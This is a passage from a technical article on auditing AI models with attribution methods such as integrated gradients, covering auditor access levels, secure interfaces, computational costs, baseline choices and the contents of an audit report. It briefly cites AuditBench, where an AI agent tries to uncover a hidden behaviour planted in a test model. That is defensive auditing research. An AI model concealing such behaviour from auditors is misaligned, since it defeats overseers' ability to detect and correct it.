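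Charnock and colleagues list theft of weights, reverse engineering and leaks of trade secrets among the risks developers face in giving auditors deeper access. They suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without handing over the parameters. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of secure computing, describes a similar proposal by the think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors compute input gradients in a protected environment with controls on what leaves it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also proposes an architecture of this kind, based on secure hardware.

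For IG, the interface could return one signed score per token instead of the full gradient. With 2,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, that reduces the output from 16 million numbers to 2,000. The auditor would still need to choose the baseline, integration rule and number of steps, because they couldn't check the error if the interface fixed these.

Grey-box access could be enough in principle if the auditor can submit altered embeddings. Moving one token's embedding slightly along the path and measuring the change in output gives that token's slope without a backward pass. For 2,000 tokens, each step takes 2,001 forward passes, about 1,000 times as much computation as one gradient. Scoring 40 passages instead of individual tokens reduces this to 41 forward passes per step, about 20 times as much computation as one gradient.

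An auditor with only black-box access has to alter the prompt and compare outputs. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer may not be due to the alteration. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a method that estimates how sensitive the output is to each token while accounting for this random variation.

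Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools and measured how often it identified a hidden behaviour in a test model. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. The best tools that only prompted the model did better than any that used activations. An auditor should therefore try prompting first and use attributions for questions that prompting doesn't answer.

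### What an audit report should state

An example from Achara and colleagues shows why an attribution percentage can't be interpreted without its baseline. In one synthetic question, a test result of eight tokens distinguishes between two diagnoses. These tokens received 2% of the total attribution magnitude when the baselines were 128 other questions, and 53% when the baseline was the same question without the test result. Both calculations passed the numerical checks.

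With the second baseline, every token that has the same embedding in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of 0, which leaves more of the total for the test result. But fitting this baseline to the question's length also changed the model's score for it. When the model processed the two prompts normally, adding the test result lowered the uncertainty score by 0.479. Relative to the fitted baseline, the score rose by 0.003, so the attributions accounted for this rise instead of the drop.

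A report should therefore state:

- the model version and number format (one of Achara and colleagues' calculations on Llama produced infinite or undefined values in one 16-bit format but not in another)
- the exact output explained, such as a logit or the log-probability of an answer
- the baseline, any changes made to fit it to the input, and the model's output before and after those changes
- the path, including whether it runs through the input embeddings or internal activations
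- the integration rule, the number of steps, and whether the points include the ends of the path
- how the calculation combines the coordinates of each token, and which tokens it leaves out
- how much individual attributions changed with more steps, alongside the completeness gap, with the worst cases as well as the average
- for a screen, how many candidates it scored, how many the auditor tested directly, and what the random sample of rejected candidates contained

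Published work often omits some of these details. The main text of Lin and colleagues' paper gives the formula for the Riemann sum but not the number of steps, so readers can't judge the approximation's numerical error.

The auditor should also set the acceptable error before looking at the results. For their IG calculations, Achara and colleagues required attribution vectors from different step counts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and a difference of at most 10% of their length. They describe these limits as practical choices for their own studies. Looser limits on the values could be enough for an audit that only selects components for testing, while one that reports a token's share to the nearest percentage point would need a much stricter limit than 10%.
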